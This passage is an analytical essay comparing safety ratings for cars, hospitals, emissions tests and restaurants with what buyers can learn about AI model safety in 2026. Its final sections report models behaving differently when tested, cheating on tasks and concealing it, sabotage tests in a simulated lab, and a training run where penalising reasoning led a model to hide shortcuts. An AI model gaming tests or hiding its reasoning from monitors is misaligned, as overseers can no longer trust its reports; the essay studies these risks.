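Here *D* is the number of deaths that year, *G* is the share of good cars on the road, and *G*₀ is the share in the first year. In an invented example, 1,000 people die in a year when 90% of cars are good, up from 10% in the first year, and *E* is 0.47. The formula gives about 650 lives saved.

| IIHS test | First year | Lives saved by 2024 | Lower death rate in good cars, belted | Unbelted |
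|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front, 40% of the car's width | 1995 | 24,920 | 19% | 44% |
| Side | 2003 | 18,224 | 47% | 58% |
| Roof strength | 2009 | 1,432 | 19% | 36% |
| Front, 25% of the width, driver's side | 2012 | 3,592 | 20% | 25% |
| Front, 25% of the width, passenger's side | 2017 | 185 | 3% | 16% |

All three authors work for the institute whose programme they assessed, and insurers decide whether to keep paying for it. Nolan, its chief operating officer, thanked the member companies for their "unwavering support" in the announcement, which the Colorado Department of Transportation reproduced as *IIHS crashworthiness tests save nearly 50,000 lives since program’s launch*. The study estimates the benefit to society at $538 billion, nearly 900 times the $600 million the insurers paid.

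The paper uses the lowest of its five totals, and once federal rules for features such as airbags had appeared, it counts only cars with those features. But the method assumes that without the tests the share of good cars would have stayed where it started for up to 25 years. It also attributes some effects of drivers' behavior to their cars. People in better-graded cars wear their belts more often, and adjusting for that lowered the total from 52,937 to 48,352. The paper does not adjust for drivers' age or sex, the car's weight, or how carefully people drive.

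Liu and colleagues measured the last of these. Two cars with almost identical crash measurements are about equally safe, even if one falls just inside the limit for an award and the other just outside. If fewer drivers die in the one with the award, it is probably because careful drivers chose it. They estimated that their habits alone made drivers of award-winning cars about 22% less likely to die.

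That is slightly more than the 19% that IIHS credits, for people wearing seat belts, to a good grade in its first front test. The two figures cover different sets of cars, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. But they suggest that the IIHS total is too high, perhaps by a lot, unless this is offset by improvements the total leaves out, such as any influence the ratings had on models that IIHS never tested.

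The detailed measurements still predict deaths after Liu and colleagues allow for drivers' habits. Other evidence supports this, with exceptions. Schumacher and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Charles Farmer, which found that in head-on crashes between similar vehicles, drivers of those graded good had 74% lower odds of dying than drivers of those graded poor. In all crashes between such pairs, the odds were 34% lower, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Farmer's study also had IIHS support.

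David Harless and George Hoffer, two economists with no tie to the institute, compared government and IIHS grades with driver deaths in models from 1987 to 2001. Virginia Commonwealth University's *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007) reports that the grades predicted deaths well for passenger cars but not for trucks. Trucks with the worst grade had lower driver death rates on average than trucks with the best. The economists urged caution about the IIHS result because few of the models they studied had an IIHS grade.

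### Building for the test

The first small overlap test struck only the driver's side, and some makers strengthened only that side. In *Small overlap gap* (2016), IIHS reports running the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating on the passenger's side too.

Some small SUVs protected the passenger much less than the driver. In the Toyota RAV4, the crash pushed the structure 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened, according to Just Auto. Even two models that looked symmetrical did substantially worse on the passenger's side. *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers* reported Mazda's reply that cars are never quite symmetrical because of the steering column and pedals. That may explain part of the gap,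 but a maker could protect both seats, as Hyundai did with the Tucson.

In 2017 IIHS added a passenger-side test because some manufacturers had been "giving short shrift" to that side, as The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) put it. IIHS also required a good or acceptable result for the 2018 Top Safety Pick+ award. On a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (good), cars with a passenger-side grade that year averaged 2.3 on that side and 3.4 on the driver's side. Today nearly every vehicle IIHS tests earns a good grade on both sides, and in 2024 IIHS combined the two grades into one rating.

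Buyers had good reason to care about protection for the front-seat passenger, who is often their partner or child, but they did not get it until somebody measured it.

Makers also aimed for particular numbers. Liu and colleagues looked at the four side-test measurements on which cars had done worst in 2005. On two of them, many results fell just inside the limit for a better grade, and by 2015 the clustering was strongest at the limit for the best grade. A maker gains nothing from improving a car beyond that limit. Liu and colleagues also found no clear sign that cars had become safer in ways that the institute's older front and side measurements missed.

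A continuous score would reward every improvement and tell buyers more than an award does. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, replacing the award with such a score led more people to choose safer cars, which cut driver deaths by 7.4%, or by 5.2% if carmakers adjusted their prices. A yes-or-no award given to the same number of cars, but based on predicted deaths instead of separate requirements, cut deaths by 3.8%. The simulation assumes car designs don't change, though. A carmaker just short of an award has a strong reason to make one more improvement, and a continuous score would weaken that incentive.

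A successful test eventually stops distinguishing one car from another. Starting in 2009, IIHS measured how much force it took to crush a car's roof by five inches, and gave a good grade if the force was at least four times the car's weight. It dropped the test in 2022 because nearly every vehicle passed.

A second reason, according to Schumacher and colleagues, is that updated federal standards had come close to what a good grade required. But in the same paper, they put the federal requirement in the lower part of the institute's marginal range. If that is right, a carmaker could now sell a car with a weaker roof without breaking the law or losing a grade. Roofs are unlikely to weaken suddenly, because most safety improvements come when carmakers redesign a model, but buyers would have no easy way to notice a weaker roof.

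IIHS has more often replaced an easy test with a harder one. It introduced the small overlap test after good grades in its older front test had become nearly universal, according to *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023). In 2022 it extended the older test to cover back-seat passengers.

### The people in the other car

A heavy car protects the people inside it partly by doing more damage to whatever it hits. Duong and Scott estimate that making a car 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death in the car it hits by about 31% of the average risk. Earlier estimates were as high as 47%.

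Crash ratings don't account for differences in weight between cars. In the front tests, a car hits a fixed barrier, which is like hitting another car of the same weight. The government warns buyers to compare overall scores only between vehicles of the same class whose weights are within 250 pounds of each other. A large pickup and a small hatchback can both earn top marks, although a collision between them would be far more dangerous for the people in the hatchback.

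Duong and Scott asked what would happen if IIHS made its award more accurate for the buyer by counting the protection that weight provides. They calculated that each extra 1,000 pounds would then raise demand for a car by about a further 20%. If the average car on the road became 100 pounds heavier, buyers would also choose cars about 7 pounds heavier to keep up. They estimated that the heavier new cars would cause additional deaths among people in other vehicles, at a cost of about $213 million a year.

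These figures are less reliable than the 11% for sales. They depend on how much an award-winning car reduces the risk of death, which the paper gives as 160%, an impossible figure. The calculation uses the equivalent of 16%, so the 160% in the text is probably a decimal-point error. If 160% were right, the effect of weight on demand would be about 2% instead of 20%.

The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. A rating that tells buyers everything about their own safety can make other people less safe, because features such as weight protect a car's occupants but increase the risk to others. Liu and colleagues therefore left weight out of their continuous score.

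Leaving weight out of the ratings stops them from encouraging people to buy heavier cars, but it gives nobody a reason to buy a lighter one. A tester could instead lower a car's grade for the harm it does to others. None of these studies tested whether buyers would respond to that, and it is doubtful that they would, since they would be paying to protect strangers. The evidence that ratings changed cars covers only protection for the people inside them.

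### What made the ratings work

Ford's campaign and the later ratings both offered buyers safer cars. The ratings had several advantages that advertising lacked:

- Insurers and governments paid for them, and insurers had a financial interest in fewer injuries.
- Every car in a test faced the same crash, and the testers published poor grades as well as good ones.
- Buyers could use the result before they bought, without understanding the measurements behind it.
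- The grades measured something that affects real injuries, and enough people die in cars each year for researchers to check.
- The safety in question mostly protected the buyer and the buyer's passengers.
- Makers could improve a poor grade by redesigning the car, and the award brought them enough extra sales to make that worthwhile.
- The testers introduced new crashes once makers had mastered the old ones or built only for the tested side.

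Money and good organisation can supply most of these, but they can't supply frequent accidents to check the grades against or buyers who are also the likely victims. Ratings of AI models therefore face a harder task. Federal standards also helped by setting a minimum level of safety for buyers who ignored the grades.

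## What competition did to quality that buyers could not see

Crash tests showed buyers how safe cars were, and carmakers then competed on safety. Without such tests, a firm can win customers by improving the qualities they can see while saving money on the rest. The best evidence on this comes from English hospitals, because the government introduced competition between them, withdrew it, and later brought it back under different rules.

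### When hospitals competed on price

The National Health Service (NHS) treats patients free of charge, so its hospitals compete for public money. From 1991, local health authorities and some family doctors bought care from hospitals and bargained over the price. They could compare prices and waiting times but knew little about how well a hospital treated its patients. Heart attack death rates for those years came out only in 1999, after a new government had dropped the policy.

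*Competition and quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) compared hospitals that had many rivals nearby with hospitals that had few, in years when the government promoted competition and in years when it did not. Permanent differences between cities and the countryside, such as how sick patients are, can't explain a gap between the two groups that grows and shrinks with the policy.

Waiting times fell where competition was stronger, but more heart-attack patients died than would have without it. In the 2003 working paper, Propper and colleagues reported that the gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995, when competition was strongest. Over the whole period, the extra deaths outnumbered the lives saved by better technology. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*,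 describe the same result as a slower fall in deaths in competitive areas, so it doesn't mean that death rates rose everywhere.

Heart-attack care was easy to neglect. Buyers had no figures on it, and ambulances usually take such patients to the nearest suitable hospital, so a hospital gained no patients by treating them well. Propper and colleagues conceded that planned treatment may have improved enough to raise quality overall. They found that hospitals got worse at something buyers couldn't see while improving on something they could.

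### When the government fixed the price

Competition returned in stages from 2002, and from 2006 patients who needed planned treatment could choose among at least four or five hospitals. Bevan and Skellern (2011), in *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?*, set out how the two markets differed:

| | 1991–1997 | From 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a treatment | Buyer and hospital negotiated it | The government set it |
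| Who chose the hospital for planned care | Health authorities and some family doctors | Patients, with their family doctor |
| Public information on quality | Very little | Waiting times, then infection and death rates |
| Outside inspection of quality | None | Regular |
| Surpluses | Hospitals could not keep them | The best-performing hospitals could |
| NHS funding | Grew slowly | Grew by about 5% a year |

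*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011), the working paper behind a 2013 article, compared hospitals in 2003 and 2007. The new rules applied to all of them, but a hospital with no rivals nearby was unlikely to lose many patients when they were free to choose. If competition saved lives, deaths should have fallen most where patients had several hospitals within reach.

To measure this, they used an index that sums the squares of the hospitals' percentage market shares. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal rivals. They based the shares on where patients were likely to go given distance and similar factors, rather than where they actually went, because a very good hospital can attract so many patients that it looks like a monopoly.

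A 10% lower index was associated with 2.46% fewer deaths among heart-attack patients, a difference that would lower the average death rate from 13.2% to about 12.9%. Deaths from all causes also fell, stays became shorter, and spending did not rise. When Gaynor and colleagues made the same comparison between 2001 and 2003, before the reform, they found no effect. This makes it less likely that hospitals with many rivals were already improving faster.

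The immediate benefit was small, because the index fell by only about 2.7% on average. That implies 0.2% fewer hospital deaths, or about 3,400 years of life saved. The heart-attack result also depends on adjusting for factors such as patients' ages. Without these adjustments, the effect on heart-attack deaths in hospital was less than half as large and not statistically significant, although the effect on all hospital deaths remained clear. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) also found that heart-attack deaths fell faster in competitive areas after 2006.

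An invented example shows why a fixed price might matter. A hospital treats 100 patients at a fixed price of £1,000 each and a cost of £800 each, so it earns £20,000. If it spends £20 more on each patient's care and this attracts 15 patients from its rivals, it earns £20,700. If it has few rivals and attracts only five, it earns £18,900, which is less than if it had spent nothing extra. Competition therefore rewards better care, provided patients or their doctors notice it.

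Now suppose that hospitals set their own prices and the buyer can see the price but not the death rate. A hospital wins no extra contracts by spending £20 more on hidden quality, but cutting £20 from it lets the hospital lower its price by £20 and perhaps win one. The more rivals it has, the more contracts it could win or lose by changing its price.

A fixed price helps only if it covers the cost of treatment. In *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021) found that after the 2006 reform, public hospitals with more rivals reduced the quality of hip and knee replacements and made patients wait longer. They think this was probably because hospitals lost money on these operations. At a price of £790, the hospital in the invented example would lose £10 on every patient, so it would not want to attract more.

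The two English markets fit the view that price competition harms hidden quality and fixed prices protect it, but comparing the two periods can't isolate the effect of the price rules, because information, inspection and funding changed as well. Propper worked on both studies, so a difference between rival camps of researchers doesn't explain the contrast. American evidence is mixed. Gowrisankaran and Town's study of the Los Angeles area, cited by Moscelli and colleagues in their 2018 paper, found the reverse. More competition for patients in the federal Medicare programme, which pays fixed prices, went with more deaths, while more competition for patients of private health plans, which negotiate prices, went with fewer.

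### Whether heart-attack deaths were the right measure

The findings on the 2006 reform appeared while the British government was planning to extend hospital competition, and they caused a bitter dispute. In *No evidence that patient choice in the NHS saves lives*, Pollock, Macfarlane and colleagues (2011) rejected the claim that competition had caused the fall in deaths. They argued that heart-attack deaths were not a valid measure of the planned care that hospitals competed to provide, and that the fall could have come from wider use of angioplasty, a procedure that reopens blocked arteries.

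Bloom, Cooper and colleagues, the researchers being criticized, replied jointly in *A response to Pollock et al. (2011)*. They pointed out that hospitals with fewer heart-attack deaths also had lower death rates overall and more satisfied patients. Adjusting for angioplasty and other heart treatments increased the estimated benefit of competition. They also accused their critics of a double standard for apparently never objecting to the study of the 1990s, which used similar data and methods and found that competition did harm.

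That last point is weaker than it looks. The 1990s study used heart-attack deaths as an example of quality that buyers couldn't see, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that these patients don't choose their hospital. The later studies also had to assume that competing for hip patients leads a hospital to improve its management in ways that help heart-attack patients too. Some evidence supports this. Bloom and others found that each additional rival was associated with better management and 9.5% lower heart-attack mortality, though Bevan and Skellern, who describe this work, suggest other explanations.

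Bevan and Skellern called the studies of the reform "serious and rigorous" but doubted that they measured the quality of planned care. In 2009–10, a hospital's overall death rate had no significant relation to how much its patients said they had benefited from hernia repairs or hip replacements, so a hospital could apparently do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

Data covering a longer period have since weakened the case for the reform. Moscelli and colleagues (2018) followed nearly 600,000 emergency patients from 2002 to 2010 and allowed for different types of heart attack and stroke. The reform had no statistically significant effect on deaths from either. It lowered deaths after hip fractures by 0.62 percentage points, from an average of 3.5%, but the true effect could plausibly have been close to zero. Surgeons often treat hip fractures in the same department as planned hip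 replacements, so hip fracture patients would be the emergency patients most likely to benefit from competition for planned patients.

Together, the later studies make it doubtful that competition on visible quality improves hidden quality much. They don't refute the finding about the 1990s, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one group of researchers and one cause of death.

### When the customer wants a lenient inspector

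Buyers of hospital care did not want more patients to die, but in some markets the paying customer prefers lower standards because other people bear the consequences.

A driver whose car fails an emissions test has to pay for repairs, while everyone nearby breathes the exhaust. Where private garages carry out the tests, a garage can please a driver by illegally passing a car that should fail. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 sites and found that garages with more competitors passed cars at a higher rate.

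Garages with more competitors were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, so being strict lost them more business. This makes it less likely that their pass rates were higher only because cars were cleaner in places with more garages. The garages were in a fairly clear race to the bottom, because if every garage had been strict, drivers would still have needed a test and no garage would have lost business to a laxer one.

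Fixing the price would not have helped. Bennett and colleagues argue that competition is especially likely to encourage such misconduct when firms can't compete on price, because they must then attract customers some other way. The hypothetical hospital with a fixed price did this by offering better care, but a garage does it by offering an easier pass.

Credit rating agencies face a similar temptation. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors rely on the grades, but the borrower usually pays for them, and a better grade lowers the interest rate it pays. Moody's and S&P dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used Fitch's growth to study how the two older agencies responded.

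Their ratings went up, which alone might have meant that borrowers had become safer, but the ratings also became less accurate. They were less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded and worse at predicting which borrowers would default. Becker and Milbourn offer several explanations, and other changes in the debt market at the time could have contributed.

One possible explanation is that an agency expecting to share its market with a third firm has less future profit to lose if investors stop trusting its ratings. A borrower who dislikes a rating also has one more agency to try. Investors could learn about bad ratings from defaults, which are public, but only after the agency had collected its fee.

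### Three conditions for a race to the bottom

These cases suggest three conditions under which rivalry lowers safety.

The first is hidden quality, which all three markets had in some form. A driver knows that a garage is lenient, but the people who breathe the fumes don't know which garage passed the car. Hidden quality matters when nobody who would punish poor quality can detect it in time.

Price pressure also makes cutting corners more tempting, as it did when hospitals bargained over contracts. The third condition is that customers benefit from lax standards. The hospitals cut hidden quality even though their customers didn't benefit, and the garages cut it without much price competition. So when quality is hidden, either price pressure or customers who benefit from laxity may be enough to lower it. Quality should be worse in a market with both, though none of these studies tested that.

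Competition can have the opposite effect when wrongdoing is discovered. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes research finding that competition deterred corporate misconduct. Firms under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Firms that misbehaved went on to do worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only if they had strong competitors, presumably because customers could then go elsewhere. In a model by Thanassoulis (2022), even a market with many small firms can avoid misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specializing, or if the wrongdoing provokes an emotional reaction.

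An AI model's ordinary reliability meets at most one of the three conditions, price pressure, while safeguards that protect outsiders can meet all three.

### When restaurants had to post their grades

Publishing hidden quality removes the first condition. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grade, usually A, B or C, in the window. Inspectors had graded restaurants before, but few diners would have known the result. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, diners began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell. Diners switching to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain the fall in admissions, so restaurants had apparently become cleaner.

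When the programme began, 58% of restaurants had an A. By 2003 the share was 83%, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Inspectors may have become more generous once a bad grade could ruin a business, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

Restaurants had some reason to be clean even without the cards. In a later paper, *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie (2009) found that belonging to a chain and having many repeat customers both encouraged good hygiene. But franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation, and hygiene still improved significantly when the cards appeared. They concluded that reputation may be a poor substitute for full information.

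The best-known result, the effect on health, may be wrong. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the 20% fall in hospital admissions with more data and concluded that the evidence did not support crediting the cards. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the cards appeared. Admissions then fell sharply in 1998 across Southern California, including in counties that had not changed their grading. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties as if they had introduced cards, they found the same benefit. They also criticized the original study for leaving out the most common cause of food poisoning apart from salmonella.

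Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles did fall relative to the rest of California. But the fall was pronounced only relative to the centre and north of the state, and was statistically insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. Cleaner habits spreading from Los Angeles to neighbouring counties could produce this pattern, but so could the end of a regional outbreak, which seems the simpler explanation.

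The evidence that the cards raised hygiene scores is much stronger than the evidence that they prevented illness. A few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so a few years of data can easily suggest a benefit that doesn't exist. But Ho and colleagues' improved methods could also have missed a substantial benefit, so they did not show that the cards failed to protect anyone.

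## Whether buyers can see how safe an AI model is

No organisation puts every AI model through the same tests and gives each a grade that any shopper can understand, as IIHS does for cars. A buyer in late 2026 has to rely on what developers publish, how outside groups grade those developers, and what a few evaluators report after working inside the companies.

### What developers disclose

Developers usually publish a *system card* with each new model, describing the tests they ran and the flaws they found. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it assesses how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. The developer pays for these documents, chooses the tests and decides what to leave out. Buyers can probably believe a developer that reports a serious flaw, because a company gains little by inventing faults. A card that lists no serious flaws is harder to interpret, since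 the tests may have been weak.

Researchers at Stanford University grade such disclosures in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, including how developers get their training data. For this item, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* cites a system card that lists public web pages, outside suppliers, paid contractors and users who agreed to share their chats. This list is useful to a buyer worried about privacy, but it reveals almost nothing about how the model behaves. The index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, although the researchers had also changed some of the questions. IBM scored 95. By Menlo Ventures' count, companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive only 5% of business spending on direct access to models, so IBM has not won many of these customers despite its openness.

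Even a careful reader of these documents can lack important evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI automating AI research. On the published evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It accepted that conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

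In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated that one of the indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The public wording was defensible, but most readers would have guessed a lower number from it.

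### Grades, benchmarks and incident reports

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest comparison of developers, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The fourth edition, released in July, covers 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute's staff gather the evidence, and seven outside experts grade the developers.

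| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | F | D |
| xAI | F | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D− |

The top three companies earned their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The index is therefore better evidence of how much a company reveals than of how safe its models are. The institute can't verify what companies tell it, and it admits that it has difficulty telling whether a company has poor safety practices or just doesn't disclose them well. One indicator is whether a company answered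 the institute's survey. xAI failed to answer for the first time and fell from fourth place to seventh, though the institute also found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

A carmaker that loses an award can find out which measurement was responsible. The Future of Life Institute gives each AI company recommendations, but its experts don't use fixed weights, so a company can't calculate how much any change would raise its grade.

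There is little sign that the grades have made companies safer. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, but American and European legal deadlines were also approaching. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to agreed danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a lasting alternative. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions businesses choosing a supplier that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in production.

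Safety benchmarks come closer to a crash test, because every model gets the same questions. Universities and nonprofits run most of the well-known ones. Stanford's HELM Safety measures resistance to harmful requests, and the Center for AI Safety measures honesty under pressure. A company's model can score well even if the company does little else for safety. Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results were better than the Future of Life Institute's reviewers expected, yet the company got an F for risk assessment. The institute treats benchmark scores as a minimum because they miss harms such as a chatbot encouraging a user's suicide.

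Incident reports cover some of those harms, and the institute now grades companies on their known incidents and how they responded. But the number of known incidents depends partly on how hard a company looks for them. OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model built for long tasks had failed in ways its existing tests had missed. The company found the failures during limited use by its own staff, suspended access and wrote new tests. A buyer who ranked developers by the number of failures they reported would penalize OpenAI for monitoring its model and disclosing what it found.

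### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that is too late to catch some of the worst dangers, which can arise when a developer's own staff use a model. Such tests could not have caught the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

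In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish information that criminals or competitors could use. Evaluators see that information and publish their conclusions instead.

OpenAI, which had promised similar access, began a more limited pilot with four organisations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lets them publish independently, although the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The terms differ a good deal:

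| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Its findings, which Anthropic can't veto | Information in agreed sensitive categories, as judged by Anthropic |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and some staff | Two reports on whether models work covertly against their developer | Confidential information, and staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |
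| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model from OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward, with transcripts and monitoring records | Its own assessment | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and some of OpenAI's own tests | A report on released models only | Non-public information and all results for internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

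*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the Anthropic terms. Most of the OpenAI terms come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes OpenAI's announcement and Apollo's public summary of its terms. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

Transluce concedes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six weeks of access are "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four outside assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the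 assessors.

It is clearer what Anthropic's arrangement can offer a buyer, because METR has already published results from an earlier round of access. That round ran from August to late October, and its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". Competition thus gives a developer a reason to hide evidence about safety even from buyers who want it.

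METR could still disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, something few buyers could have worked out for themselves.

The evaluators' independence is harder to judge. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs, and METR secured funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, partly because Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. IIHS, by contrast, can buy cars and publish poor grades without a carmaker's permission. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees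 of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

The companies also choose their evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but leave fewer people able to compare rivals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closest to a common inspection. The participating developers shared their most capable internal models for the report, but they also decided which non-public facts METR could disclose.

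### Why a car is easier to grade

A car buyer gets much the same car that was crash-tested, but an AI developer can change a model after its release. Customers also connect the model to other software, called a harness, that lets it use tools and carry out tasks. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out in EconoTimes' report that a better harness can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A grade for the model alone may therefore be a poor guide to the agent a customer runs, and assessing the whole agent is expensive.

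Testers can also run out of hard enough tasks. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and still couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. AI models are harder to test than cars because people use them for almost anything, including attacks no tester has thought of, while a crash test needs to cover only a few kinds of collision.

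Some AI models, unlike cars in a crash test, act differently when they recognize that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that this has become more common, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI lab to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The researchers also measured how well the models could tell the simulation from real use, because good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model knows it is being tested.

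Models also cheat on tests, which can make the results unreliable. METR (2026) tried to measure the longest software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, judging length by how long a task takes a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the publication, though METR made no changes to its conclusions at their request.

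The most dangerous models are often ones that buyers cannot try. A developer may use a stronger model internally for months before the public hears of it, and may never release it. Customers cannot test such a model themselves, but an accident with it could still harm them.

The worst failures are also too rare to measure easily in tests. To be 95% confident that a model fails disastrously less than once in a million tasks, a tester would need to run about three million realistic tasks without a disaster. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a million customers who each gave the model ten tasks a day would see about ten disasters a day between them. Researchers could check cars' crash-test grades against thousands of road deaths, but nobody can check a rating for catastrophic AI risk that way because there have been too few disasters.

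### When the warning sign disappears

Many developers watch for bad behavior by reading the reasoning a model writes while working out an answer. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this written reasoning.

The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts in its reasoning, but it had not necessarily stopped taking them. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

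This was an accident in one training run, so the percentages may not apply to other models. But the problem is more serious than the one IIHS found when carmakers strengthened only the driver's side, which IIHS could expose by crashing the passenger side. Penalizing a model's reasoning during training makes that reasoning less reliable, and testers use it to find the problem. A developer that wanted better safety scores might be tempted to do this on purpose.

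METR drew a similar lesson from GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated and concealed misbehavior fairly openly. METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed these faults and did not train its models to keep them out of their reasoning. It wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models could have learned to evade detection. A buyer comparing two models by their number of known faults therefore can't be sure which is safer.

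### What a large customer can check

Buyers can see much of what makes a model safe for them, but much less of what makes it safe for other people. Benchmarks show whether a model refuses obviously harmful requests, and the AI Safety Index may help a buyer distinguish Anthropic's safety practices from xAI's, but neither shows how often criminals get past a model's safeguards. For catastrophic risks, buyers mostly have to trust an evaluator's summary of evidence they can't see.

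Large businesses can learn more about a model's safety than consumers can. A consumer who has a few hundred chats is unlikely to encounter a rare failure or recognise a pattern. A bank can record every task its AI agents carry out and have its auditors review a sample. If a model makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a bank that checked 30,000 would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The bank can also test the complete agent, including its harness, under the conditions in which the agent will be used, and repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model. It could give the same tasks to two suppliers competing for its contract, which is closer to a crash test than anything available to the public.

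Relatively few such customers might be enough to influence developers. Most of the revenue in Kharazian's records comes from 1% of the businesses, which are also the buyers best able to pay for tests. If a developer fixes a fault for one of them, every other customer may benefit.

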